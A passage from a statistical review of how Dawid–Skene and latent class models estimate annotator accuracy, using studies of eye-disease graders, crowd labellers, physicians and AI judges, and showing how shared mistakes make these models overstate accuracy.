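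| One output per doctor, weights that vary by photograph | 20.63% | 9.12% |

The best network made about 115 fewer errors than the baseline on the five grades. Training the baseline on labels from Welinder and Perona's 2010 EM algorithm removed only about three. Separate outputs for each doctor can show that one grades strictly and another leniently, which the algorithm's reliability scores can't. Guan and colleagues also argue that a network generalises better when it has to predict more detail. In support, they found that training the baseline on five grades instead of two cut its error on "moderate or worse" from 11.27% to 9.92%.

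Unlike a Dawid–Skene model, the network has no true class in its calculation. Each output predicts how one doctor would grade a particular photograph, whereas a confusion matrix describes how a doctor grades retinas of a given true class. An output can therefore reproduce a doctor's mistakes perfectly without identifying them as mistakes. The learned weights are higher for doctors whose outputs help to predict their colleagues' grades, so they don't measure accuracy, and Guan and colleagues point out that a doctor who makes unusual errors will tend to get extra weight. The method could even run on photographs with one grade each, because the shared layers take the place of overlap between doctors.

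The lower error rate is therefore weak evidence of how well anyone has estimated the doctors' accuracy. Guan and colleagues plotted the reliability scores from EM but did not compare them with adjudicated grades. As a precaution, they had kept every doctor who graded test photographs out of the training data, so they could not make that comparison on the test set.

EM could have corrected many of the doctors' labels without improving the classifier much, so the tiny gain also doesn't show that its reliability scores were wrong. The quality of training labels can have little effect on a classifier's error. In a separate experiment with handwritten digits, Guan and colleagues replaced half the training labels with random wrong ones, and the test error rose only from 1.01% to 2.29%.

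### Individual, majority and adjudicated grades

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) scored individual experts directly. Three retina specialists and three general ophthalmologists each graded the same photographs, 1,813 of which were clear enough to use, so each photograph had six grades. The retina specialists then discussed every photograph on which they had disagreed. Their consensus grade was moderate disease or worse for 210 photographs.

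| Grader | Sensitivity for moderate or worse | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Each retina specialist | 74.4% to 82.1% | 99.1% to 99.3% |
| Majority of the three specialists | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Each ophthalmologist | 74.9% to 76.4% | 97.5% to 99.1% |
| Majority of the three ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 98.1% |

The specialists' majority vote missed 25 of the 210 cases, 22 of which were graded as no retinopathy. After discussion, the specialists raised 97 of the majority grades and lowered 16.

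Krause and colleagues did not fit a Dawid–Skene model, but their figures suggest what it could add. These specialists miss disease much more often than they report it falsely. If one of them sees moderate disease and the other two don't, a majority vote dismisses the finding. But with the sensitivities and specificities above and independent errors, Bayes' theorem gives it a probability of about 40%, so the photograph deserves another look. The one-coin model would miss this because it assumes that each specialist is equally accurate whether or not disease is present.

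Adjudication could not correct a mistake that all three specialists made, because they discussed only the photographs on which they had disagreed. If each specialist independently called early disease healthy 90% of the time, as in the earlier example, all three would do so in 73% of cases, and they would never discuss those cases. A Dawid–Skene model fitted to the same grades would also treat them as healthy, so its estimates could match the adjudicated standard well even though both were wrong about those cases.

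Some disagreements were about definitions. For macular edema, a swelling near the centre of the retina, some specialists counted deposits within two disc diameters of the centre and others only those within one. The specialists also refined the boundaries between retinopathy grades during discussion, and later said they had been more precise than in everyday practice. A doctor can therefore score low against the consensus because they used a different rule, which training could fix quickly.

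The choice of reference standard also affected how much an AI system seemed to improve. Krause and colleagues trained networks on images of increasing resolution and scored how well they ranked photographs with at least mild disease above healthy ones, with 1 as a perfect score. Higher resolution improved the score by less than 1% against the specialists' majority, but raised it from 0.952 to 0.984 against the adjudicated grades. This is probably because sharper images reveal microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels that graders often overlook. Detecting one that the majority missed lowers a system's score against the majority's grades.

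A national screening programme in Thailand had a weaker design for comparing graders. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, 13 graders each graded photographs only from their own region, and an algorithm graded them all. The overlap graph was therefore a star with the algorithm at its centre, and these grades alone could not determine anyone's accuracy. Retina specialists supplied a reference standard, but if a photograph had not gone to adjudication and the grader and the algorithm gave it the same grade, that grade counted as correct, so a mistake they shared raised the measured accuracy of both.

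### Word senses and political texts

Outside medicine, Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) fitted the full Dawid–Skene model to text labels in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*. They asked 228 untrained crowd workers to pick the dictionary sense of a word in each sentence. The study covered 45 words, with about 1,000 sentences per word and 20 to 25 labels per sentence. For the verb "add", 57 workers took part, so any two of them labeled about 115 to 180 of the same sentences on average. Trained students provided the comparison labels, but about 90% of the sentences they labeled had only one student label, and there was no answer key.

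The confusion matrices showed patterns that an agreement rate would hide. For example, the model estimated that when one worker chose the first sense of "help", the correct answer was often the sixth, so even that worker's wrong answers carried information about the right ones.

For 42 of the 45 words, the model gave at least 80% of the sentences a label with a probability above 0.99. Probabilities this high are easy to reach with 25 independent labels. If workers choose between two equally common senses and are right only 65% of the time, a vote of 17 to 8 already gives a probability of 0.996. But if the workers share a misunderstanding, more votes only raise the model's probability for the wrong sense.

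The verb "meet" shows how hard this is to check. In 19% of its sentences, the trained student chose the sense "fill or meet a want or need", while the largest group of workers chose "satisfy a condition or restriction". The dictionary's editors later removed the sense that the workers preferred. The workers may have been wrong, or the two senses may never have been distinct enough to have a right answer. Passonneau and Carpenter prefer the model's labels because they come with probabilities and cost $0.33 each, compared with $0.70 for a student's. Those are good practical reasons, but they don't show that the estimated accuracies are correct.

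A much smaller study illustrates the risk of reading too much into such estimates. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), two research assistants and two of the authors each compared the same 60 pairs of statements about immigration, choosing the statement that expressed more fear or calling it a tie. The Dawid–Skene model estimated a mean ability of 0.697 for the assistants and 0.740 for the authors. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues suggest that the assistants' lower reliability partly explains the disagreements.

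If we read ability as accuracy, the difference is 4.3 percentage points. Even with an answer key for all 60 pairs, its standard error would be about 6 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The authors may also have agreed with each other because they had discussed the concept while designing the study, which would make them look more accurate. The abilities apply only to unusually hard pairs, because Licht and colleagues selected pairs on which two scoring methods disagreed strongly.

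Using Dawid–Skene instead of majority vote made little difference when testing which scoring method better matched the new judgments. Excluding ties, scores from a language model beat the other method 41 to 1 with majority-vote labels and 35 to 1 with Dawid–Skene labels. The choice affected individual labels more. On one pair, two annotators called a tie and the others chose opposite statements. The Dawid–Skene label for that pair was one of the statements rather than a tie, but with a probability close to one half.

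### Physicians who grade AI answers

Evaluations of AI systems now use panels much like the hospital's. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, asked ten physicians to judge five language models' answers to 3,800 medical questions. All ten judged the answers to 200 core questions. For each of the other 3,600, two of nine physicians judged the answers, and the tenth joined them if they had not settled every answer. The final label was a simple majority of the physicians who gave an opinion, and the study did not estimate the physicians' accuracies.

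The physicians' labels overlap enough that a Dawid–Skene model could have been fitted to them. On the core questions, every physician shares items with every other, and each answer has up to ten labels, enough to estimate sensitivity and specificity separately. The other questions would also help. Philipp and colleagues assigned them by rotating through the nine physicians with an offset. If the offset was constant, the pairs of physicians form either a ring of nine or three triangles, which are all odd cycles.

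The answers can also be grouped by which of the five language models wrote them. The share of correct answers ranged from 17.8% to 66.0% across models, so the groups differ in prevalence. Hui and Walter's method could then estimate the physicians' sensitivity and specificity from two labels per answer, if their error rates are the same for weak and strong models.

Published agreement rates give a rough estimate of physicians' accuracy. Pairs of physicians agreed on 84.1% of the core answers on average. In the one-coin model, equally skilled physicians would then each be right about 91% of the time. If their errors were independent, a consensus of nine would almost always be right, so a tenth physician should agree with it about 91% of the time. The actual figure was 88.3%, which suggests that disagreements cluster on certain answers and that a single accuracy per physician is too simple a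 model.

Estimated accuracies would probably not change many labels if the physicians are similarly skilled, but the prevalences could matter. The weakest language model was right only 17.8% of the time. If two physicians disagree about one of its answers and the tenth calls it correct, the majority label is "correct", but with physicians who are 91% accurate, the probability that the answer is correct is only about 69%. The tenth physician broke ties between two others on 2,537 of the 18,000 answers outside the core, or 14% of them.

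Two features of the study could still bias a Dawid–Skene model's estimates. All the physicians saw the same reference answer from a set of student flashcards, so an error in it could mislead them all. The physicians could also decline to judge an answer. The typical physician did so for 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest, so labels were not missing at random.

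Other recent evaluations would be harder to use. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), two groups of physicians scored the same 2,750 AI responses to clinical cases. Residents made up 80 of the 90 physicians in the first group, and the second group of 45 had none. If one physician from each group scored each response, the design is the same as the hospital's pairing of juniors with seniors, and we could not tell from agreement rates which group is more accurate. *ClinConsensus* reports agreement between the groups but does not estimate individual scores.

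Expert graders of mathematical proofs are rarely assigned at random, because few people can judge every field. Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, matched 48 graders to problems in their own research areas. Each of the 272 problems had five AI-written proofs and went to two graders where possible, with a third to settle disagreements. An average grader therefore saw about 11 problems, too few for a precise estimate of that grader's strictness. Matching by field also makes it hard to separate strict graders from weak proofs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on every problem about differential equations but on only 27.3% of those in combinatorics. If combinatorialists are stricter, some of that gap comes from the graders, and comparing combinatorialists with one another would not reveal it. Having a few graders from neighbouring fields score the same proofs would help.

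*The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) also assigned problems by background and availability, and let judges abstain. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), two experts graded more than 40% of the solutions, but they worked in the same room, discussed their disagreements and could consult an AI system's verdict before choosing a grade. Discussion may well have improved the final grades, but estimating each expert's accuracy would require the grades from before the experts talked or saw the AI's verdict, if the organisers kept them.

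## Theory and simulation of experts who share mistakes on hard items

A Dawid–Skene model cannot represent an item that is hard for every expert. If two experts agree more often than chance, the model attributes the agreement to skill, even when both gave the same wrong answer.

Suppose the hospital's specialists are each right on 90% of ordinary photographs, but 10% of all photographs are hard. In the first case, all the specialists give the same wrong answer on every hard photograph, so each is right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of photographs overall. Two specialists agree on 82% of the ordinary photographs and all the hard ones, so their overall agreement rate is 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 = 83.8%. The agreement rate minus the disagreement rate is 0.676. Under the one-coin model, this difference is the product of two equal skills, so the estimated skill is √0.676 = 0.822 and the estimated accuracy is 91.1%,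 compared with the true 81%.

In the second case, the specialists guess independently on the hard photographs. Their true accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86%. They agree on half of the hard photographs, so these add nothing to the difference between the rates of agreement and disagreement. That difference is 0.9 × 0.64 = 0.576, which gives an estimated accuracy of 87.9%.

| | True accuracy | Agreement between two specialists | Estimated accuracy |
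|---|---|---|---|
| No hard photographs | 90% | 82.0% | 90.0% |
| Same wrong answer on hard photographs | 81% | 83.8% | 91.1% |
| Independent guesses on hard photographs | 86% | 78.8% | 87.9% |

The specialists with a common blind spot look slightly better than they would if there were no hard photographs at all.

The second gap arises because the model assumes that errors are independent given the true class, while here they are independent only given both the true class and the photograph's difficulty. Even though the specialists don't copy each other, when one is wrong, the photograph is probably harder than average, so a second specialist is wrong 24% of the time instead of 14%.

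Each specialist has a skill of 0.8 on nine tenths of the photographs and 0 on the rest, an average of 0.72. The model should recover the square of this average, 0.518, but the hospital observes the average of the squares, 0.9 × 0.8² + 0.1 × 0² = 0.576. The average of the squares exceeds the square of the average by the variance of skill across photographs, which is zero only when skill is the same on every photograph. The same rule applies to the first case, where skill on the hard photographs is −1, so the average skill is 0.62 and the variance is 0.29 instead of 0.06.

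Neither gap shrinks with more photographs. With 60,000 photographs shared equally among all pairs of twelve specialists, the standard error would be about half a percentage point, but in the first case the estimates would cluster around 91% instead of 81%. Better overlap doesn't help either, because every pair has the same product, so a triangle, a cycle of five and a complete graph all lead to the same wrong estimates.

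The fitted model's probabilities for individual photographs are also inaccurate. In the first case, when two specialists agree, the model gives their answer a 99% chance of being right, but it is right only 87% of the time. Agreement among more specialists can be less reliable. When all twelve label a photograph and give the same answer, they are right only 72% of the time, because twelve specialists rarely all get an ordinary photograph right but always agree on a hard one.

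### When the estimates are too high and when they are too low

For any two annotators, the observed product is

cᵢⱼ = s̄ᵢs̄ⱼ + vᵢⱼ

where s̄ᵢ is annotator i's average skill and vᵢⱼ is the covariance of the two annotators' skills across items. (If annotators also copy each other's slips on an item, that adds to vᵢⱼ.) Equally skilled annotators who struggle with the same items have a positive covariance, so their estimated accuracy is too high.

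If annotators have different weaknesses, the covariance is negative and the triangle formula underestimates their accuracy. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of photograph, and each of three specialists guesses on a different kind but is right 95% of the time on the other two. Each specialist is then right 80% of the time overall. Any two of them are both good at only one kind, so their product averages 0.9² / 3 = 0.27, and the triangle formula gives an accuracy of 76% instead of 80%.

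A mixture of the two errors arises when only some annotators share mistakes. Suppose three specialists are each right 90% of the time, but the second and third trained together and are both wrong on 3.25% of photographs instead of the 1% that independence implies. This raises the average product of their labels, coded as ±1, from 0.64 to 0.73. The triangle formula for the first specialist divides by this average, so the estimated accuracy of the only specialist with independent judgment falls to 87.5%, while the estimates for the other two rise to 92.7%.

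Medical statisticians call such models latent class models because the true class is hidden. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, by Pepe and Janes, derives closed-form estimates for three tests with separate sensitivities and specificities. Like the triangle formula, these estimates are based on associations between test results, so one can trace how a shared error biases each estimate. The paper also uses the EM algorithm to explain the bias. If three specialists miss a case together, the expectation step gives that retina a high probability of being healthy, and the maximisation step then counts all three answers as correct.

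### The class that the labels define

Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, distinguishes the true class from the latent class, which is whatever division of the items best explains the labels. The model estimates error rates for the latent class. Building on a 1988 result by Uebersax, Spencer shows that these rates are never higher than the true error rates if two conditions hold:

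- an annotator's two error rates for the latent class, false positives and misses, add up to no more than 1, and
- once we know an item's latent class, its true class gives no further information about the labels.

Some truly diseased retinas belong to the latent diseased class and the rest to the latent healthy class. The true sensitivity is an average of the rates at which specialists say "diseased" in these two groups. By the first condition, the rate is at least as high in the latent diseased class, so including retinas from the latent healthy class cannot raise the average. The same proof works for specificity.

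Suppose 30% of retinas are diseased, and a third of these show an early form of the disease. Specialists call 95% of the other, ordinary cases diseased, but they respond to early cases exactly as they do to healthy retinas, calling 5% of each diseased. The model's latent diseased class then contains only the ordinary cases, so the model estimates a sensitivity of 95%, whereas the true sensitivity is ⅔ × 0.95 + ⅓ × 0.05 = 65%. Errors are independent within each latent class, so the model fits perfectly no matter how many specialists label each photograph. Denwood, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) similarly point out that the sensitivity and specificity of veterinary and medical tests are always relative to a latent class that depends on the tests and populations in the study.

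The second condition fails for the two specialists who trained together. The latent class doesn't explain their shared mistakes, so Spencer's inequality doesn't rule out underestimating the independent specialist's accuracy, and the model does underestimate it.

Spencer compares the model with known answers in two datasets. One contains the three hearing tests that Pepe and Janes analysed. In the other, 954 University of Maryland graduates answered three questions about whether they had received a failing grade, counting a D as failing, and the registrar's records showed the true answers.

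| Test or question | False positives, model | False positives, actual | Misses, model | Misses, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing test 1 | 12.9% | 40.1% | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Hearing test 2 | 13.3% | 36.0% | 23.8% | 37.5% |
| Hearing test 3 | 31.2% | 53.7% | 10.2% | 24.9% |
| "Did you ever receive a D or F?" | 2.5% | 2.9% | 2.1% | 26.2% |
| "Did you ever receive an unsatisfactory or failing grade?" | 1.2% | 1.8% | 45.1% | 59.0% |
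| "What was your worst grade?" | 3.2% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 25.0% |

The model underestimates 11 of the 12 error rates, and the exception is small enough to be chance. About a quarter of the graduates with a failing grade didn't report it when asked the first or third question, but the model estimates these misses at 1% or 2%. This is probably because people who hide or forget a bad grade do so every time, so the latent class is closer to "people who report a failing grade" than to "people who received one". The model correctly identified the second question as the worst of the three.

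Spencer adds that underestimated error rates don't show which kind of mistake is more common, because the estimated prevalence is also wrong. In the first hearing test, the model estimates a prevalence of 54%, with misses making up 8.6% of all results and false positives 5.9%. The true prevalence is 42%, and misses make up 14.1% of results and false positives 23.3%. A clinic that relied on the model would try to reduce misses, even though false positives are more common.

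The inequality also weakens when the model uses features of the items, as the models with a trained classifier do. Spencer derives a correction that the analyst can estimate from the data and applies it to 271 criminal trials. Judges stated what verdict they would have given, and both judges and juries rated the strength of the evidence. The model estimates that judges would have convicted 37% of the defendants in the latent "not guilty" class, and that juries did convict 25%. The correction is −18 percentage points for judges and −0.3 for juries. If Spencer's other assumptions hold, the true rate for juries is at least about 25%, apart from sampling error, but the true rate for judges could be as low as 19%. The true class is itself debatable, because a defendant may have committed a crime that the prosecution did not prove.

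### A hidden third group of items

Specialists rarely respond to early disease exactly as they do to healthy retinas. A small difference makes the error detectable in principle but hardly changes the bias. In *On the robustness of latent class models for diagnostic testing*, Schofield, Maze and colleagues (2021) used rapid tests for leptospirosis, a bacterial infection, in Tanzania to study what happens when a model with two latent states is fitted to a population that has more. The estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence were badly biased, but goodness-of-fit checks, which compare predicted with observed frequencies, could not routinely detect the extra states.

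The trained-classifier example, in which eleven of the twelve specialists call early disease healthy 90% of the time, has the same structure and is simple enough to calculate. Suppose that three of those eleven label each photograph, with an unlimited number of photographs. Solving the three-label equations for these specialists gives

- a prevalence of 20% instead of 30%,
- a sensitivity of 95% instead of 67%, and
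- a specificity of 94% instead of 95%.

If we use the prevalence estimated from the other eleven specialists, the estimated specificity of the twelfth, who recognises early disease, is 85% instead of 95%. These errors are nearly the same as those from the classifier trained on single labels, and a third label per photograph doesn't prevent them.

With three labels, the two-class model fits these data exactly. With four labels from equally accurate specialists, the data contain one more independent frequency than the model has parameters, which could show that the model is wrong. However, the model predicts that the specialists will split two against two on 1.6% of photographs, and the true figure is only about 0.1 percentage points higher. The hospital would need about 120,000 photographs with four labels each to have an 80% chance of detecting this misfit at the 5% significance level.

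Other violations are easier to detect, but usually still hard. *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research* (Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues, 2016) simulated violations of independence in scenarios based on three real diagnostic studies. At the sample sizes typical of such studies, goodness-of-fit tests lacked the power to detect violations large enough to matter. The standard tests were also unreliable with sparse data, where many combinations of results occur rarely or never. The parametric bootstrap worked better. It generates many artificial datasets from the fitted model, refits the model to each one and checks whether the real data fit unusually badly compared with the artificial data. A hospital with two labels per photograph should use this method instead of standard tables, although it can't make up for information missing from the labels.

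### What sparse labels can test

An even cycle in the overlap graph doesn't determine anyone's skill, but it does allow a check on the model. If four annotators follow the one-coin model, each pair's product is the product of two skills, so

c₁₂c₃₄ = c₁₃c₂₄ = c₁₄c₂₃

because all three expressions equal s₁s₂s₃s₄. Two labels per item are enough to test this if all six pairs share items. Four specialists who share photographs in a square can test one of the equalities, even though they can't learn their own accuracies. A triangle has the opposite problem. It has three products for three skills, so some set of skills fits almost any data, and the only warning sign is an impossible skill above 1. An isolated pair of annotators offers no test at all, since some pair of skills will match any rate of agreement.

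The test can reveal a clique. Suppose specialists 1 and 2 trained together and have a product of 0.73, while the other five pairs have products of 0.64. Then c₁₂c₃₄ is 0.467 and the other two expressions are 0.410. Even if the hospital already suspected those two specialists, it would need about 1,700 shared photographs per pair to detect this difference 80% of the time. The all-pairs design for twelve specialists provides many equalities to test, because it has 66 products and only 12 skills. But it is much less sensitive for any one pair, because a product based on nine photographs has a standard error of about 0.26, and the excess here is only 0.09.

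A more serious weakness is that the test can miss mistakes that all the experts share. In both cases at the start of this section, all the products are equal, so all three expressions are equal too, and four equally good specialists with a common blind spot pass the test perfectly.

Independent guessing on hard items satisfies the equalities even when the specialists differ in skill. Each product is then 0.9sᵢsⱼ, where sᵢ is specialist i's skill on ordinary photographs, and all three expressions equal 0.81s₁s₂s₃s₄. Every estimated skill is about 5% above the true average skill, so the specialists are ranked correctly, but the error can't be detected from the pairs. A common wrong answer on hard items violates the equalities when skills differ, but only slightly. If the specialists are right on 95%, 95%, 75% and 75% of ordinary photographs and all make the same mistake on the hard 10%, the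 expressions are 0.269, 0.255 and 0.255.

Four labels on the same photograph provide a better test, because hard photographs change how often the specialists split two to two. If the hospital knew that its specialists were equally skilled and the classes equally common, it would need about 2,100 such photographs to detect the independent guessing 80% of the time, and about 13,000 to detect the shared wrong answer. The shared wrong answer produces a far larger bias but is harder to detect, because unanimous wrong labels look like unanimous correct ones.

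### Models that allow for dependence

Statisticians have extended latent class models so that annotators' errors can be related. In *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, Albert and Dodd (2004) found that choosing the wrong form of dependence can bias the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. With few tests, likelihood comparisons and other model checks may not show which form is right. Albert and Dodd derived large-sample results to show that the problem is general and not just due to too little data, and used simulations and real data to show its practical effects.

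An extreme example shows how two forms can fit equally well. Suppose the hospital collects enough labels to establish that the specialists always agree on 10% of the photographs and behave like independent annotators with 90% accuracy on the rest. In one model, the 10% are obvious photographs that everyone gets right, so accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 91%. In the other, everyone gets them wrong, and accuracy is 81%. If the specialists call half of these photographs diseased and the two classes are equally common overall, both models predict exactly the same distribution of labels. No number of photographs or labels per photograph can then distinguish the models, so the hospital has to find out what those photographs really show.

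The choice matters less when dependence is milder and the analyst models it in roughly the right form. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 datasets for each of four patterns of dependence in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*. Each dataset contained 500 people, half of them infected, who all took five tests. One test imitated a bacterial culture, with a specificity of 99%, and the other four imitated blood tests for antibodies, with specificities of 90%. All five had a sensitivity of 65%. To create dependence, the simulation gave each infected person a random effect that raised or lowered the sensitivity of all four blood tests together. For the middle half of infected people, this sensitivity lay between 48% and 78%. Some datasets instead had a similar effect on the specificities for uninfected people, and some had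 both effects.

Keddie and colleagues then fitted five models to each dataset. One treated the culture as perfect, one assumed independent errors, and the other three allowed errors to be dependent in infected people, uninfected people or both. They checked how often each model's 95% credible interval contained the true value, which it should do with 95% probability.

When the blood tests were dependent among infected people and the model ignored this, most estimates of sensitivity had little bias, but the intervals for the blood tests' sensitivity contained the true value only about 80% of the time. The culture was affected most, although it had no part in the dependence. The model underestimated its specificity, and fewer than 15% of the intervals contained the true value. This is probably because all four blood tests miss some of the same infected people, and when the culture detects one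 of them, the model counts the result as a false positive. The same thing happens to the independent specialist in the triangle example.

Allowing dependence among infected people largely removed this bias. When the errors were in fact independent, the extra flexibility raised the uncertainty by no more than 2%. Keddie and colleagues therefore recommend allowing for such dependence even when there is little reason to expect it. The most general model gave noticeably less precise estimates for the culture. Between 3% and 13% of its runs, depending on the pattern of dependence, had convergence problems, so the averages exclude them.

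The simulation is a favourable test of these models because the data came from the same kind of random effect that the models assume, so it doesn't answer Albert and Dodd's objection. The data were also much richer than the hospital's, with five results for every person. With two labels per photograph, a model can't estimate the variance of difficulty in the independent-guessing example, because every value fits the pairs equally well if the experts' estimated skills are adjusted slightly.

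Keddie and colleagues also reanalysed real results from 320 patients with fever in northeast Thailand, who had taken five tests for melioidosis, another bacterial infection. Models that allowed dependence within only one pair of tests predicted too few patients with five negative or five positive results. The model that allowed dependence between tests in both infected and uninfected patients reproduced these frequencies and fitted best. Its estimates of the blood tests' specificities differed by 2 to 9 percentage points from those of a model that allowed dependence only in infected patients. The frequency of unanimous results is thus a useful check when each item has several labels, but with two labels per item it is just the agreement rate.

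### The case for using the models anyway

The study of leptospirosis tests prompted two published commentaries. One was Albert's *Continued controversy in using latent class models for estimating diagnostic accuracy* (2021), which appeared 17 years after the warning by Albert and Dodd. The other was by Nandini Dendukuri, who had helped develop Bayesian models with dependent errors. According to the reply by Schofield and colleagues, *Rejoinder to “On the robustness of latent class models”* (2021), Dendukuri argued that statisticians should work with experts on the disease to build realistic models. On this view, an analyst who knows that the population contains a third group should include it in the model, and the failure of a two-state model is no reason to reject the whole approach.

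For the hospital, this would mean asking the specialists which photographs are hard and why before fitting the model. If they know that early disease is hard to recognise, the model can have a separate class for it. The advice is sound, but it helps only with difficulties that somebody on the panel has noticed, so the model would not account for a mistake that all the specialists make without knowing it.

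Another argument for latent class models is that the usual alternative, treating an imperfect reference test as if it were always right, is often worse. Keddie (2024) gives an example with 200 people, 10% of whom are infected. The reference has a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 90%, and a new test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 70%. Scored against the reference, the new test appears to have a sensitivity of 48% and a specificity of 67% (51% and 68% without rounding counts to whole people). In the 2023 simulation, the model that treated the culture as perfect underestimated the specificity of the blood tests by 10 to 20 percentage points under every pattern of dependence, and none of its intervals for that specificity contained the true value. A model that wrongly assumed independence did much better.

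Independence can also be a reasonable assumption. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* used a latent class model to assess several methods of identifying a gene variant. It found no convincing evidence of correlated errors, though it acknowledges that a general positive correlation between tests would make them all look too accurate. Earlier work on the same gene had found no correlated errors between laboratories that used the same method. The simulations by Van Smeden and colleagues are a reason to be cautious about such negative findings. Still, laboratory errors on a clear-cut genetic question are probably less correlated than the errors of specialists who learned from the same textbooks and look at the same blurred photograph.

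Whether the correction makes an AI system's score more accurate depends on which mistakes the system makes. In the earlier example, the specialists all give the same wrong answer on hard photographs. A system that is right on 95% of both ordinary and hard photographs agrees with a specialist on 77.9% of them. Correcting this score with the estimated specialist accuracy of 91.1% raises it to 83.9%, which is closer to the truth but still far too low. A second system that is right on 95% of ordinary photographs but makes the specialists' mistake on every hard one has a true accuracy of 85.5%. It agrees with a specialist on 87.4% of photographs, and the correction raises its score further above the truth, to 95.5%. The hospital would choose the second, less accurate system with or without the correction.

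## Measurements of shared mistakes in people and AI judges, and attempts to correct for them

How much a Dawid–Skene model overstates accuracy depends on how often annotators make the same mistakes. Researchers can measure shared mistakes only when they have a better standard than the annotators' own labels. The most detailed measurement, in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), is of AI judges.

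### Nine judges that count as two

Kohli gave the same questions to nine language models from seven companies. Three of the four tests used datasets in which 100 people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the more plausible of two hypotheses. Each of these three tests used 1,000 items, split equally among those on which people disagreed a little, moderately and a lot. The fourth test used 1,000 items from RewardBench, where the judge chooses the better of two AI responses and the right choice is known.

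To measure shared errors, Kohli marked each judge 1 on every item it got wrong and 0 on the rest, and correlated these marks for each pair of judges. If the average correlation is φ, a panel of k judges has

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

A panel's effective number of votes is the number of independent judges whose average error would vary as much as the panel's does. On MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Five of them were worth 1.96, and adding more similar judges could not raise the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

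| Dataset | Effective votes | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 70.7% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 77.6% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 89.5% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Using Dawid–Skene instead of majority vote made no practical difference. Dawid–Skene got 13 fewer items right on MNLI, one fewer on SNLI, eight more on AlphaNLI and the same number on RewardBench.

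On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. All nine were correct on 290 items and unanimous on 319, so they chose the same wrong label on 29 of the 51 items and split between the two wrong labels on the other 22. A unanimous answer was therefore wrong 9% of the time, while a model that assumes independence would estimate that chance at a small fraction of 1%.

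The MNLI results also show that agreement can badly overstate accuracy. The judges' agreement corrected for chance (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.55, which means that pairs of judges gave the same label to at least 70% of items. With three classes, 70% agreement implies an accuracy of 83% under the one-coin model, but the judges' average accuracy was 67.5%.

Kohli's conclusion that no weighting of the votes can make up for correlated judges is too strong. At least one judge was right on all but 51 of the roughly 280 MNLI items that the majority got wrong. On SNLI, giving all the weight to the best judge would have closed almost half the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. But nobody can identify the best judge from the votes. Kohli also tried weights based on the judges' known accuracies, and even these left the SNLI result at 77.7%.

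Changing the wording of the question, the order of the labels or the randomness of the models' output barely affected the correlation, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.456. Mixing judges from different companies didn't help much. Judges from the same company had an average correlation only 0.047 higher than judges from different ones, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The items the judges got wrong were mostly not the ones people disagreed about. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar human disagreement, the correlation fell to 0.06.

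### Two judges of riddles, and errors in the reference standard

*CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu et al., 2026) had AI systems answer riddles written by native speakers of 51 languages. Native speakers graded most of the answers, and two other models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, graded most of the rest. Both judges did well on the usual test, which is agreement with people about whether an answer was correct. Their kappa with people was 0.79 to 0.81, compared with 0.80 between two people. Yet the judges shared about two thirds of their errors. If their errors had been independent and each judge had been wrong on, say, 10% of answers, they would have shared only a tenth of them.

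Some of the shared errors have an obvious cause. Each judge rejected 25% to 29% of the answers that people accepted as valid alternatives to the official solution, compared with about 5% of other correct answers. The judges were also lenient toward the strongest systems. Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted 24.6% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected, but only 9.0% were accepted by both judges, so the second judge caught more than half of Gemini 3.5 Flash's mistakes.

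Nguyen and colleagues found that people disagreed with each other on 27% of the answers that the two AI judges disagreed on, 8.4 times the rate for other answers. Sending disputed answers to people is therefore a good way to find ambiguous cases, but it can't find the mistakes that both judges make.

Correlations of this kind need to be corrected for errors in the reference standard. When the reference is wrong and two judges are right, both are marked wrong. Suppose two judges make independent errors on 10% of items and the reference is wrong on a random 5%. Each judge then appears to be wrong 14% of the time and both appear to be wrong 5% of the time, which gives a correlation of 0.25 even though their errors are independent. Some of the correlation on MNLI and the riddles probably arises this way. Reference errors are less likely to explain the 0.44 that Kohli measured on RewardBench,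 where the right choice doesn't depend on a vote.

### What is known about human experts

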